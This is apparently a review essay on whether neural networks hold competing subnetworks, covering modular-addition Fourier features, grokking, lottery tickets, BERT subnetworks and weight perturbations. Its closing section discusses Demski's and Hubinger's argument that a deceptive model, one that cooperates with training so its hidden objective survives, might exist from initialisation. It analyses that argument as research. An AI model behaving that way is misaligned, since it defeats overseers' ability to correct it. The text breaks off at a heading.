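The first part on the right is a wave in a + b with phase 2φ. It raises the correct answer's score most when the output wave's phase, ψ, is also 2φ. On average over all pairs, this frequency adds ½u²v cos D to the correct answer's score, where D = 2φ − ψ is the misalignment.

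While all the weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, and training simply tries to raise this contribution. Products of waves with different frequencies average to zero, so each frequency develops as if the others were absent:

du/dt ≈ 2p u v cos D

dv/dt ≈ p u² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p (4v + u²/v) sin D

(He and colleagues print a minus sign inside the last bracket, but their equations for the two phases give a plus.) The misalignment shrinks towards zero, and larger waves align faster and grow faster. Once a wave is aligned and has grown somewhat, u² is close to 2v², which gives dv/dt ≈ 2pv². This growth is faster than exponential, so a small lead becomes a large one. Suppose two aligned waves have output sizes of 0.020 and 0.018. When the first reaches 0.20, the second is at 0.095. If the approximation still held when the first reached 2.0, the second would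 be at only 0.17, so a lead of 11% would have become a factor of twelve.

He et al. proved that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the neuron with high probability. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, but their ticket is one frequency's starting size and phase in one neuron, not a whole subnetwork as in Frankle and Carbin's conjecture.

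At this stage, the frequencies compete only in how fast they grow, and none grows at another's expense. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) also treats the frequencies as approximately independent, in networks trained with some wrong labels. They interfere with one another later, once the weights are large enough to change the network's predictions and weight decay limits their total size.

The result does not extend to every neuron. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) studies a network with a single ReLU neuron and separate input weights for the two numbers. With positive probability, random starting weights lead the neuron either to stop responding to any input or to memorize one entry of the addition table. In both cases its weights stay spread over all the frequencies. One such neuron can't solve the task anyway, so the counterexample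 limits the theorem more than it changes what we should expect in wide networks.

### Why several frequencies remain

One frequency wins in each neuron, but the winner varies across neurons. In He and colleagues' trained network, the 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found the same pattern in a generalized version of the task, with winners spread almost evenly over the possible frequencies. Ding and colleagues' network kept fewer frequencies, but it was also designed differently, with a shared embedding and strong weight decay.

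The neurons depend on one another because each adds noise as well as signal. As He and colleagues showed, a neuron's useful wave is multiplied by cos²(w(a − b)/2), which is close to zero for some pairs (a, b). With p = 11 and numbers that differ by 5, this factor is 0.02 for frequency 1 and 0.92 for frequency 2, so frequency 1 contributes almost nothing for those pairs and frequency 2 supplies the signal instead. Other noise depends on a neuron's phase and cancels when neurons of the same frequency have evenly spread phases.

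With all frequencies equally represented and this noise cancelled, the score of candidate c is proportional to

−1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b]

where each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo p and 0 if not. For 8 + 6 with p = 11, the correct answer 3 scores 4.5. The doubles of the two inputs, 16 and 12, wrap around to 5 and 1, and these wrong answers score 1.75. All the others score −1. The network is right because the false peaks are lower than the true one.

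He and colleagues also built networks with 128 neurons and p = 23 and varied how many frequencies the neurons shared. Guessing gives a loss of about 3.1.

| Frequencies used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 0.00000003 |
| All 11 | 0.000000000000007 |

Ding and colleagues found similar cooperation in trained networks. When they kept only one of the surviving circles, the network could not do the task. With two circles the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. They also tried limiting which frequencies were present in the starting weights. When they kept only the frequency that would normally become strongest, training revived others and the network ended with four circles. When they kept the two that would normally become strongest, the network solved the task using just those two, and did so faster than usual. When they kept two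 random frequencies, at least three circles survived. The starting weights therefore favor certain frequencies, but the trained network still usually uses several together.

### Sparse and dense subnetworks

Different frequencies all help compute the same rule. Memorization and general calculation are better candidates for competing solutions, since they give different answers on unseen inputs. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for separate groups of neurons behind them in a parity task. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, all 1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of three of them. The network had to learn from 1,000 examples which three to multiply.

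The network had 1,000 hidden neurons. Merrill and colleagues looked for the ones that mattered by removing those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. The remaining subnetwork was large during memorization and shrank sharply at the moment of grokking. In five runs, it ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Those sizes match two hand-built solutions for computing parity. One uses eight neurons, each detecting one combination of the three inputs, and the other is a modified version that needs six. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the five runs produced it.

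Until just before the transition, the final neurons had weights about as large on average as those of other neurons. Their weights then grew rapidly while the other neurons' weights slowly decayed. After the transition, these few neurons alone reproduced the whole network's predictions, and the rest of the network predicted worse than before.

Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one. The sparse subnetwork clearly takes over, but they identified its neurons after training, as lottery ticket researchers do. Those neurons were largely inactive during memorization, so the evidence suggests that training built the sparse solution late rather than strengthening one that already existed. The dense subnetwork also did more than memorize. In a separate experiment on modular addition, a transformer that had seen a + b could also answer b + a before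 it grokked.

The two solutions may sometimes share neurons. When He and colleagues produced grokking with p = 23, each neuron already had a leading frequency mixed with weaker ones by the end of memorization. At that point, the network answered the training pairs and their mirror images correctly but failed on all other pairs. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies from the same neurons. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) likewise finds that when a network reaches 50% accuracy on unseen pairs, only 6 to 13 frequencies carry useful information about them.

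During the takeover, both solutions fit the training data, so fit alone can't explain why one replaces the other. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the outcome to the size of the weights each solution requires. The general solution produces equally strong logits with smaller weights, so weight decay favors it. Memorization requires larger weights with every added example, while the general solution requires about the same. With little enough data, memorization can use the smaller weights, and further training on a reduced dataset can make a network stop generalizing. In many of those runs, test accuracy fell almost to zero.

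*Patterning* (2026) explains that Bayesian inference over a network's weights favors the simpler of two solutions with equal loss. But exact inference would apply that preference as soon as the data were available. Grokking involves a long delay because gradient descent has to build one solution and dismantle the other.

### Tickets that shorten the delay

In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) tested whether networks generalize late because finding a good subnetwork takes so long. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalized, then extracted a lottery ticket from it by magnitude pruning. This "grokked ticket" learned to answer the unseen pairs at almost the same time as the training pairs.

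Smaller weights did not explain the improvement. When Minegishi and colleagues scaled down the starting weights of dense networks to match the ticket's total size, the networks generalized much later. Sparsity did not explain it either, since masks made before training by SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow did worse than no pruning. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites a ticket experiment of this kind as evidence that weight size alone does not explain grokking, though researchers still dispute the role of weight size.

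The epoch at which Minegishi and colleagues made the mask mattered most. Masks from before epoch 25,000 produced tickets that did not fully generalize, and each ticket's success reflected how well the dense network was doing at that point. The mask changed fastest between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy also rose fastest. The useful information entered the mask as the dense network learned to generalize. An early mask might have isolated a finished general solution if one had been competing all along.

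Minegishi and colleagues also started from a network that had memorized the training pairs, froze its weights and used edge-popup to search for a mask. Test accuracy reached 68% after 600 epochs and 92% after 2,000. Ordinary training with weight decay reached only 53% after 600 epochs but 100% by epoch 1,400. They conclude that finding a good subnetwork is enough for generalization. But edge-popup can also find accurate subnetworks in random weights, so its success here is weak evidence that the memorizing network already contained a competing solution that generalized.

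### Strategies that share parts

The clearest rivalry between different rules appears in a small transformer that Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied. The network had two attention layers. In each example it saw two images of handwritten characters with their labels, then a third image to label. One of the first two always showed the same character as the third. The labels stayed fixed throughout training, so two strategies could work:

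- **Context strategy:** find the matching image in the example and copy its label.
- **Memory strategy:** recall which label the character had in training, find that label in the example and copy it.

Swapping the two labels in a test example distinguishes the strategies, because the context strategy gives the swapped label and the memory strategy gives the usual one. The network's answers followed the context strategy almost entirely at first and the memory strategy later. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training examples.

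The strategies shared the second layer, which copied labels to the output. Only the first layer changed its role. Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training. All but the very earliest versions behaved much as they had before. When the researchers froze the first layer at any point, the balance between the strategies stopped shifting.

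Sharing also helped the losing context strategy form. On data that only the context strategy could solve, a new network made little progress for a long time. With a second layer taken from a network that had ended up using the memory strategy, it learned quickly. Since that network had used the context strategy earlier, Singh and colleagues repeated the test with a network trained only on data for the memory strategy. Its second layer helped only if they took it after roughly 10 million to 32 million examples. Once the memory strategy had fully formed, the context strategy never appeared. They call this mix of competition and cooperation "coopetition".

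They reproduced the pattern with a simple loss function:

L = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + λ‖a ⊗ d‖²

E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the context and memory strategies. Each strategy depends on three lists of trainable numbers: a, b and c for context, and d, b and c for memory. Both use b and c, just as the real strategies share the second layer. The loss multiplies the two errors, so learning either strategy lowers it, but with a positive μ, only the memory strategy can bring the product to zero. The last term penalizes having a and d at once. Since d is longer, it takes more time to learn. In simulations, a nearly reaches its target and then returns to zero as d grows.

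If μ is zero, the network keeps the faster strategy permanently. Singh and colleagues therefore tried to make the context strategy as accurate as its rival by making the matching image identical to the one the network had to label. The context strategy then lasted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer either.

### Rivals or parts of one answer

The frequencies fail the test of computing different functions, because each wave in the table above puts the correct answer first and the task has no other inputs on which their answers could differ. With a prime modulus, the frequencies are also interchangeable, since multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant turns one frequency into another and keeps all sums correct. A particular set of training pairs may favor some frequencies slightly, but two networks with different surviving frequencies still perform the same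 addition. Within a network, the surviving frequencies combine to produce one answer, and each compensates where others are weak.

A frequency also doesn't predict anything useful before training selects it. It starts as a random wave whose input and output phases rarely match until training aligns them. The two strategies in Singh and colleagues' transformer compute different functions, but neither works at the start, and the parity neurons do little until shortly before they take over.

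Networks trained on modular addition are unusual because researchers can measure each frequency's share of the output. But the network adds logits, whereas a Bayesian mixture averages probabilities. In the example of 8 + 6, each of the three waves, taken alone at its share of the strength, gives the correct answer a probability of 40%. Averaging these forecasts would leave the probability at 40%, while adding the logits raises it to 99.6%. A mixture can't give an answer a higher probability than the highest any of its members gives it, so this output is not a mixture of the three forecasts.

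The candidates also change while they compete. A frequency's size and phase change together, and the first layer of Singh and colleagues' transformer loses one strategy as it develops the other. How fast a frequency grows depends on how much it currently adds to the correct answer's score. Early in the competition, that contribution depends on the frequency's starting size and alignment, not on whether it offers a better rule.

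Unequal data can change this. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) represents each number by a pattern of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learns the strongest wave first and then adds the weaker ones to the same solution, whereas Bayesian updating would have shifted weight from one hypothesis to another.

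## Subnetworks of language models that generalize differently

In modular addition, the surviving frequencies all compute the same sum. Language allows more competing rules, because two rules can agree on nearly every ordinary sentence but disagree on unusual ones. Researchers have looked for such rules inside individual trained language models by removing parts of a model or slightly changing its weights.

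The results can seem to support three different claims. The most modest is that different subnetworks extracted from the same trained model can compute different functions. The second is that small changes to the trained weights can produce models with different abilities. The third is that the model already averages the predictions of these functions whenever it answers, which would make it a Bayesian mixture. The first two could both be true of a model that computes a single function.

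### Tickets in BERT

The early work studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned by filling in hidden words in large amounts of text, and users then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a particular task. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) reported subnetworks of the pre-trained model that matched full BERT after fine-tuning, with 40% to 90% of the weights removed, depending on the task. A subnetwork found with the original fill-in task also worked on other tasks.

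*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) likewise found that removing some of BERT's weights before fine-tuning could leave its performance about the same. Good subnetworks were not rare, which fits earlier studies that concluded BERT has many more weights than it needs.

Redundancy would produce many interchangeable subnetworks, but subnetworks with equal scores on ordinary test data can follow different rules. Researchers already knew that copies of BERT fine-tuned in separate runs with different random seeds scored alike on familiar data but differed widely on sentences written to expose shortcuts. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for the same disagreement between subnetworks of one fine-tuned model.

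### Same score, different mistakes

The experiments used two tasks. In MNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In QQP, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. A model can do well on both by checking how many words the two texts share, so other researchers had written harder tests on which this shortcut fails. One of them, HANS, pairs "The doctor advised the president" with "The president advised the doctor", and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" with "The actor ran". In both pairs, the first sentence contains every word of the second, but the second doesn't follow from it.

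To find subnetworks, Bhaskar and colleagues froze the fine-tuned model and attached a switch to each of its 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and to each layer that processes words separately. When a switch was off, the part's average output over the training data replaced its actual output. They adjusted the switches by gradient descent to remove a set share of the parts while keeping the subnetwork's predictions close to the full model's. For each share, they ran the search with 12 random seeds. The search never removed a word-processing layer, so the subnetworks differed only in their attention heads.

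At 50% sparsity, all 12 subnetworks came within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on MNLI, but they differed widely on HANS.

| Test | Full model | Subnetwork 5 | Subnetwork 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.3% | within 3 points | within 3 points |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 86.7% | 19.5% | 41.4% |
| HANS, "if" clause | 33.0% | 50.2% | 18.0% |

Subnetwork 5 did better than subnetwork 8 on one kind of HANS pair and worse on the other. The correct answer to all of these pairs is that the second sentence doesn't follow, so a subnetwork that gave this answer more often would score higher on both kinds, even if it handled "if" no better. The two subnetworks must therefore respond differently to grammar, which supports the claim that one can extract different functions from one model.

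At 70% sparsity, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on the harder pairs. Accuracy on those pairs fell fairly smoothly as sparsity rose, and no subnetwork sparser than 30% generalized as well as the full model.

Bhaskar and colleagues found similar disagreement in two other models of about the same size. Twelve half-pruned subnetworks of RoBERTa scored between 84.1% and 85.8% on MNLI but between 45.6% and 79.8% on the "if" pairs. The pattern was less clear in GPT-2. Its average score on the "if" pairs rose from 26.9% to 33.9% when sparsity increased from 40% to 60%, but its scores fell on pairs where the second sentence does follow. This may be because GPT-2 also learned shortcuts for answering no.

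### A core with additions

Bhaskar and colleagues first considered whether BERT held separate subnetworks that competed during fine-tuning, as Merrill and colleagues had proposed for the parity task. If so, the subnetworks for different rules should consist of different parts, and the smallest subnetwork that matches the full model should shrink when the model begins to generalize.

Neither prediction held. Nine attention heads appeared in every one of the 24 subnetworks, including those that failed on HANS. If the searches at 70% sparsity had chosen heads at random, the expected number of heads common to all 12 subnetworks would have been 0.00008. The same nine heads also appeared in subnetworks that Bhaskar and colleagues extracted from a version of the model saved just before it began to generalize. Four of the nine attended to words that occur in both sentences, and several others attended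 to neighboring words or to the marker between the sentences. The QQP subnetworks shared eight heads, five of which were also among the nine MNLI heads.

Bhaskar and colleagues call these heads the heuristic core. In their account, BERT first learns simple features such as word overlap and later generalizes by adding heads that use the core's output. The best evidence comes from removing heads from the full model.

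| Heads removed | MNLI | Swapped | Preposition | "If" clause | Reported belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| Three core heads | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |

The last four columns are kinds of HANS pair. Removing three of the core's heads nearly eliminated the model's ability to handle swapped sentences, while accuracy on MNLI fell by less than three points. If the core merely competed with a better rule, removing part of it should have helped on the HANS pairs. The better rule needs the word-overlap heads, presumably because the model has to match up the words before it can check whether they have changed roles. But the core is not uniform, since removing one of its heads in layer 10 raised the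 score on the "if" pairs from 33.0% to 41.1%.

The growth in subnetwork size is weaker evidence against separate subnetworks than the shared heads and the removal experiments. Bhaskar and colleagues measured the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy was within three points of the full model's. On the harder pairs, this size rose steeply as the model learned to generalize. But before then the full model failed on those pairs, so a small subnetwork could match it by failing too. The size would also have risen if a large, separate subnetwork that generalized had replaced a small one that relied on a shortcut.

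Nine heads are also only a small part of a half-pruned subnetwork, which keeps about 70 heads. Most of the difference between subnetworks 5 and 8 must come from the other heads, which may well implement partly different rules. Like the two strategies that shared a layer in Singh and colleagues' small transformer, those rules aren't self-contained. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with seven billion weights or more may generalize differently.

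### Whether pruning creates the differences

Removing parts of a model can produce a function that the full model never computed. Suppose a model scores pairs of sentences and answers "follows" if the score is positive. It adds 2 if the sentences share many words. One group of heads subtracts 3 if the subject and object are swapped, and another subtracts 3 if the second sentence came from an "if" clause in the first. A swapped pair with many shared words scores −1, so the model correctly answers "doesn't follow". Without the first group of heads, the same pair would score 2 and the answer would be "follows".

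Removing the first group leaves a subnetwork that fails on swapped pairs, and removing the second leaves one that fails on "if" pairs. Both still do well on ordinary sentences. The full model has one rule with two corrections, but someone who saw only these subnetworks might conclude that it has two rival rules. Averaging the subnetworks' scores doesn't reproduce the model's behavior. For a swapped pair, the scores are 2 and −1, and their average of 0.5 gives the wrong answer.

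BERT's subnetworks may have formed this way. The search kept their predictions close to the full model's on familiar sentences, where the corrections hardly matter, so which corrections survived could have been a matter of chance. That would explain why subnetworks from different seeds stayed accurate on different kinds of HANS pair. If so, the extracted functions are real, but they are only parts of the model's rule.

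Pruning can also introduce behavior that the original model didn't have, and a mask with more on/off switches can introduce more of it. Bhaskar and colleagues removed whole heads partly because masks over single weights are flexible enough to produce behavior completely unlike the original model's. BERT has 144 heads and 12 word-processing layers, so one of their masks holds at most 156 bits. A mask over every weight in a 125-million-weight model could hold up to 125 million bits. Switching off a few well-chosen parts can break a rule the model has learned, but a 156-bit mask can encode little of a new rule.

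The data used to search for a subnetwork also matter. In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on colored digits whose color usually predicted the correct label, and the resulting networks relied on color. They then learned a mask on the frozen weights and found a subnetwork that recognized digits by shape. They propose a "functional lottery ticket hypothesis" that a full network contains a subnetwork that does better outside the training distribution.

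The search for the shape-reading subnetwork, however, used labelled images from the new distribution, in which color no longer predicted the digit. These images were therefore examples of the rule that the search was meant to find. Since mask searches also succeed in untrained networks, this result is weak evidence that training had produced a shape-based rule in the network. Running the same search on an untrained copy would show how much the trained weights contributed.

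Zhang and colleagues also developed a practical method that finds the mask using the given training data, then retrains the subnetwork from its original starting weights. After retraining, the subnetwork no longer computes anything it took directly from the biased model. Their results are more relevant to which structure learns well than to which rules a trained model contains.

Ordinary pruning doesn't reliably find such subnetworks. *Training Debiased Subnetworks With Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2023) describes an unavoidable generalization gap in subnetworks from standard pruning methods, and uses unbiased examples in its own search.

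De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, did not need a separate unbiased dataset. They froze the weights of biased image classifiers and removed whole neurons or filters, using only the original training images and a label for the misleading feature in each image. Their method favors subnetworks that classify the images correctly while making the misleading feature harder to read from the last hidden layer. They report that the subnetworks are competitive with the best existing methods before fine-tuning and outperform them after it.

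This search still uses the original images to favor one rule over the other, by reweighting them. If there are C classes and the misleading feature agrees with the label in a share ρ of the images, an agreeing image gets the weight 1/(Cρ) and a conflicting one gets (C − 1)/(C(1 − ρ)). With ten classes and 95% agreement, these weights are about 0.105 and 18, so each conflicting image counts 171 times as much. De Moura Matos and colleagues state that they want the subnetwork to behave differently from the original. Since they can only remove whole neurons, their success is still better evidence than Zhang and colleagues' that the biased network contained useful features, though it doesn't establish that those features formed a complete competing rule.

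Removing a suspected module from the full model is a more direct check of whether the model uses it than running the module alone. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) learned masks on frozen weights to identify those that served a single class in image classifiers. Removing these weights significantly reduced accuracy on that class, so the full network had been using them.

### Weights that reinforcement learning changes

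Another way to look for subnetworks is to compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* for models trained with seven algorithms that use rewards for good answers or preferences between answers. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, 86.0% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on written examples left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

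As in Adewuyi and colleagues' experiments, the unchanged weights remain in use, so the mask shows where training made a difference but not whether the changed weights could do anything alone.

Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the starting model, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. With PRIME, one of the algorithms, the partially trained model scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained model. The two final models agreed on 90.5% of their weights. Most of that agreement was guaranteed, because the second run froze the roughly 80% of weights that the first run had left unchanged. Of the weights that the second run did train, only about half ended within 0.00001 of their values in the first run. At a tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched.

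Repeated runs tended to change the same weights. The table gives the share of one run's changed weights that the other run also changed, with the share expected by chance in brackets.

| Difference between the runs | First run's changes found in the second | Second run's changes found in the first |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
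| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the pre-trained model contains a partly transferable structure. Rounding could explain some of the overlap more simply. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a format with two or three significant digits. The values it can store are about 0.00006 apart near 0.01 and about 0.000015 apart near 0.003, so a small update can change a small weight but be rounded away in a larger one. Because every run starts from the same weights, the same ones would tend to change each time.

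The choice of weights may not matter much. Reinforcement learning may usually change one set even though many others would work, as the sets that Adewuyi and colleagues selected at random did.

Training on text that the model was already likely to produce best predicted sparse changes. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference. So the better model lies close to the starting weights, at least when the training text is familiar. But Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test whether separate runs learned different rules, and their results can be explained without rival solutions.

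### Task experts near pretrained weights

Random changes can improve a large language model too. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added noise to every weight of a pre-trained model and tested the result. If θ stands for the weights, each new model is

θ′ = θ + σε

where ε is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve and σ sets the size of the noise. Most of their measurements used σ = 0.005, so a typical weight moved by several hundred times the amount that Mukherjee and colleagues counted as no change. They defined solution density as the probability that such a model beats the original's score s by at least a margin m:

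δ(m) = P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

When m = 0, this is the share of random changes that don't lower the model's score. Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes to each of several Qwen2.5 models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, no change to the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) matched the original's score, while 64% of changes to the largest (32 billion) did. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, the share rose from 8% in the smallest model to 60% in the largest.

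Gan and Isola also tested whether the same changes helped on different tasks. They ranked 500 changed models by their scores on each of seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. Their measure of diversity is one minus the average correlation between the rankings for two tasks. It is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. The measure rose with model size, and many models did well on some tasks and poorly on others, so Gan and Isola conclude that the changed models are specialists.

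Unrelated rankings can have a duller cause. If each random change merely flipped a few answers by luck, the rankings would be unrelated as well. A better test is whether models chosen on some questions do well on new ones. Gan and Isola ran such a test with a method called RandOpt:

1. Make up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of the model.
2. Score each copy on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the best 50.
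4. Let those 50 vote on the answer to each new question.

Across models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with equal training compute. The accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights rose from 79.8% to 87.1% on GSM8K. Even the single best copy improved substantially on the original, so luck on the training questions doesn't fully explain the gains.

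Voting accounts for much of the gain, and it helps other methods too. On Countdown, models trained by three standard methods all reached about 79% by voting over 50 answers. Formatting also accounts for some of the gain. In another test on GSM8K, 19.0% of all the answers became correct only because the new models wrote them in the required form, and another 12.3% because they solved problems that the original had got wrong. Some of these "experts" may have no skills that the original lacked.

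The search could have added very little, because choosing 50 copies out of 5,000 takes only about 400 bits, compared with 469,000 bits for the digit masks from earlier. A method for solving word problems can't fit in 400 bits, so that ability must come from the pre-trained weights. Gan and Isola's control supports this, since RandOpt scored close to zero when it started from untrained networks. Their results are the best evidence that different functions lie near the trained weights, and the worry about pruning doesn't apply because they removed no weights.

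A small experiment suggests that the diversity comes from training on varied data. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue several kinds of curves, including straight lines, sine waves and square waves. Small random changes to its weights then made it continue the same curve in many ways, which resembled the kinds it had seen. A network trained only on straight lines continued a line almost perfectly, and changing its weights produced little variety. In an untrained network, small changes had almost no effect on the shape of the output.

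The pre-training loss combines many tasks, so it can stay flat while performance on individual tasks rises and falls. Two models could therefore differ on particular tasks even if they were linearly mode connected on the combined loss.

### Whether the model averages its neighbors

Gan and Isola propose treating a pre-trained model as a distribution over models instead of a single one. However, the distribution comes from noise they add to the weights. In normal use, only the model with the original weights makes predictions.

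The model's output might still equal the neighbors' average. Let f(θ) be the probability that the model gives to some answer, and let g be the gradient of f with respect to the weights. For small enough noise,

f(θ + σε) ≈ f(θ) + σ g·ε

The noise is as often positive as negative, so the last term averages to zero and the neighbors' average prediction is about f(θ). This holds for any smooth network, including an untrained one, so it is not evidence of a mixture. With larger noise, the approximation fails and the average can differ from the model's prediction.

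The neighbors also lack mixture weights that could respond to evidence, because the bell curve fixes how much each one counts regardless of what it predicts. The candidates don't stay fixed either, since training moves the center and every neighbor with it. RandOpt does select among fixed candidates by their success, but the selection and vote counting happen outside the model. Gan and Isola also trained a single model to imitate the 50 voters. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this gave 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 76.4% from voting and 58.8% for the original model. The gain would have been much smaller if the original model had already been averaging those voters with useful mixture weights.

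Removing a component is a sharper test of whether a network averages separate solutions. In the example of the machine that prints 1s, deleting hypothesis A from the mixture and rescaling leaves B's forecast of 0.6 unchanged. If BERT averaged a word-overlap rule with a grammatical one, deleting the overlap heads should likewise have left the grammatical rule intact. Instead, the accuracy of Bhaskar and colleagues' model on swapped sentences fell from 86.7% to 3.6%.

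## The argument that a deceptive subnetwork exists from the start

If a network did hold several solutions at once, one of them might be deceptive. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised this possibility in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), using a strict definition of deception from Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Under this definition, a deceptive model plans towards an objective that differs from the training objective and spans many rounds of training. It understands the training process and its own place in it, and it cooperates so that training won't change its objective. Such a model would look safe until it had a good opportunity to act otherwise.

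### Demski's argument

Call the real training process T. The argument has four steps:

1. Someone clever enough could design another training process, T′, that produces nearly the same behavior as T on everything T covers but harmful behavior on some other inputs.
2. On the lottery ticket view, T′ works because the untrained network already contains a suitable subnetwork.
3. T starts from the same untrained network, so that subnetwork is there too.
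4. The subnetwork performs well on T, so T gives no reason to reject it and may well find it.

Demski devised this argument as an objection to one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly. The existence of T′ alone didn't seem a good enough reason to expect harm from T, though Demski was less sure of this by the time of the essay.

The argument is a problem for safety proposals that work like a proof by induction. They assume that a randomly initialized network is not deceptive, then try to show that each training step keeps it that way. If a deceptive candidate is present from the start, that assumption is false. In the comments, Demski made the point using the ensemble learning hypothesis. If learning sorts through hypotheses already in the random starting weights, a network large enough to learn either honest or deceptive behavior would begin with both.

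### What it borrows from Solomonoff induction

The same worry arises for Solomonoff induction, the ideal mixture over all computer programs. Sterkenburg notes that researchers now regularly use it in explanations of deep learning. A comment under *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), a review of the debate, treats the lottery ticket hypothesis and Solomonoff induction as versions of one idea: a space of models exists at the outset, and learning raises the weight of some and lowers that of others instead of building a model step by step. On this view, deceptive models are "there from the start". Biological evolution, by contrast, took a long time to build anything like an agent.

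In Solomonoff induction, the premises hold by definition. The mixture contains every program, including deceptive ones, and each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. A deceptive program 20 bits longer than an honest one therefore starts with about a millionth of the honest program's weight. The ratio stays the same as long as both predict equally well, so data on which they agree neither eliminates the deceptive program nor raises its weight relative to the honest one. To show that deceptive programs have real influence, one also has to argue that some of them are short.

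The argument still has to be established for neural networks. A comment on *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* (2021) distinguishes two claims. The first is that any function expressed by a large share of the possible weight settings is simple. The second is the converse, that every simple function is expressed by a large share of them, and the argument relies on this one to give a short deceptive program a large share. According to the comment, the proofs behind Mingard and colleagues' work establish only the first claim. Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem on narrow networks comes closer to the converse, but it doesn't cover short programs in general.

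### Tickets in the tangent space

John Wentworth proposed a different set of tickets in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021). Wentworth doubted that an untrained network contains a circuit that recognizes dogs, but thought a version of the lottery ticket idea could survive if the tickets were not subnetworks. Let θ₀ be the starting weights and Δ the change that training makes to them. If Δ is small,

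f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Δ·∇f(x; θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output for input x changes as each weight rises. For a network that computes w₁w₂x, with both weights starting at 1, raising each weight by 0.01 gives 1.0201x, and the approximation gives 1.02x. Raising each by 1 instead gives 4x, but the approximation gives 3x.

The tangent space is the set of all functions on the right-hand side, one for each Δ, and each function is a ticket. The starting weights determine this set before training begins. Wentworth relied on evidence that training changes the weights of very large networks only slightly, so the function that training finds should lie close to this set.

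If each training example has a single number as its answer, it gives one equation that Δ must satisfy, and each weight gives one unknown. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, Δ can move in at least 950,000 independent directions without changing the network's output on any training example. Many tickets therefore fit the training data perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. In Wentworth's account, SGD discards the tickets that don't fit and in effect picks one of the rest at random.

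Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, concluded that if deceptive tickets exist from the start and fit the data, each has as good a chance as any other ticket, so we should expect deception if they outnumber the aligned ones. A commenter on *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, a summary of Demski's essay, asked why deceptive tickets would be more numerous. Another commenter pointed out that a rock also "contains" deceptive agents if one views it as a giant mixture of computations. Since the tangent space holds infinitely many tickets of both kinds, the outcome depends on how much probability each kind receives rather than on how many there are.

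### One prediction from infinitely many candidates

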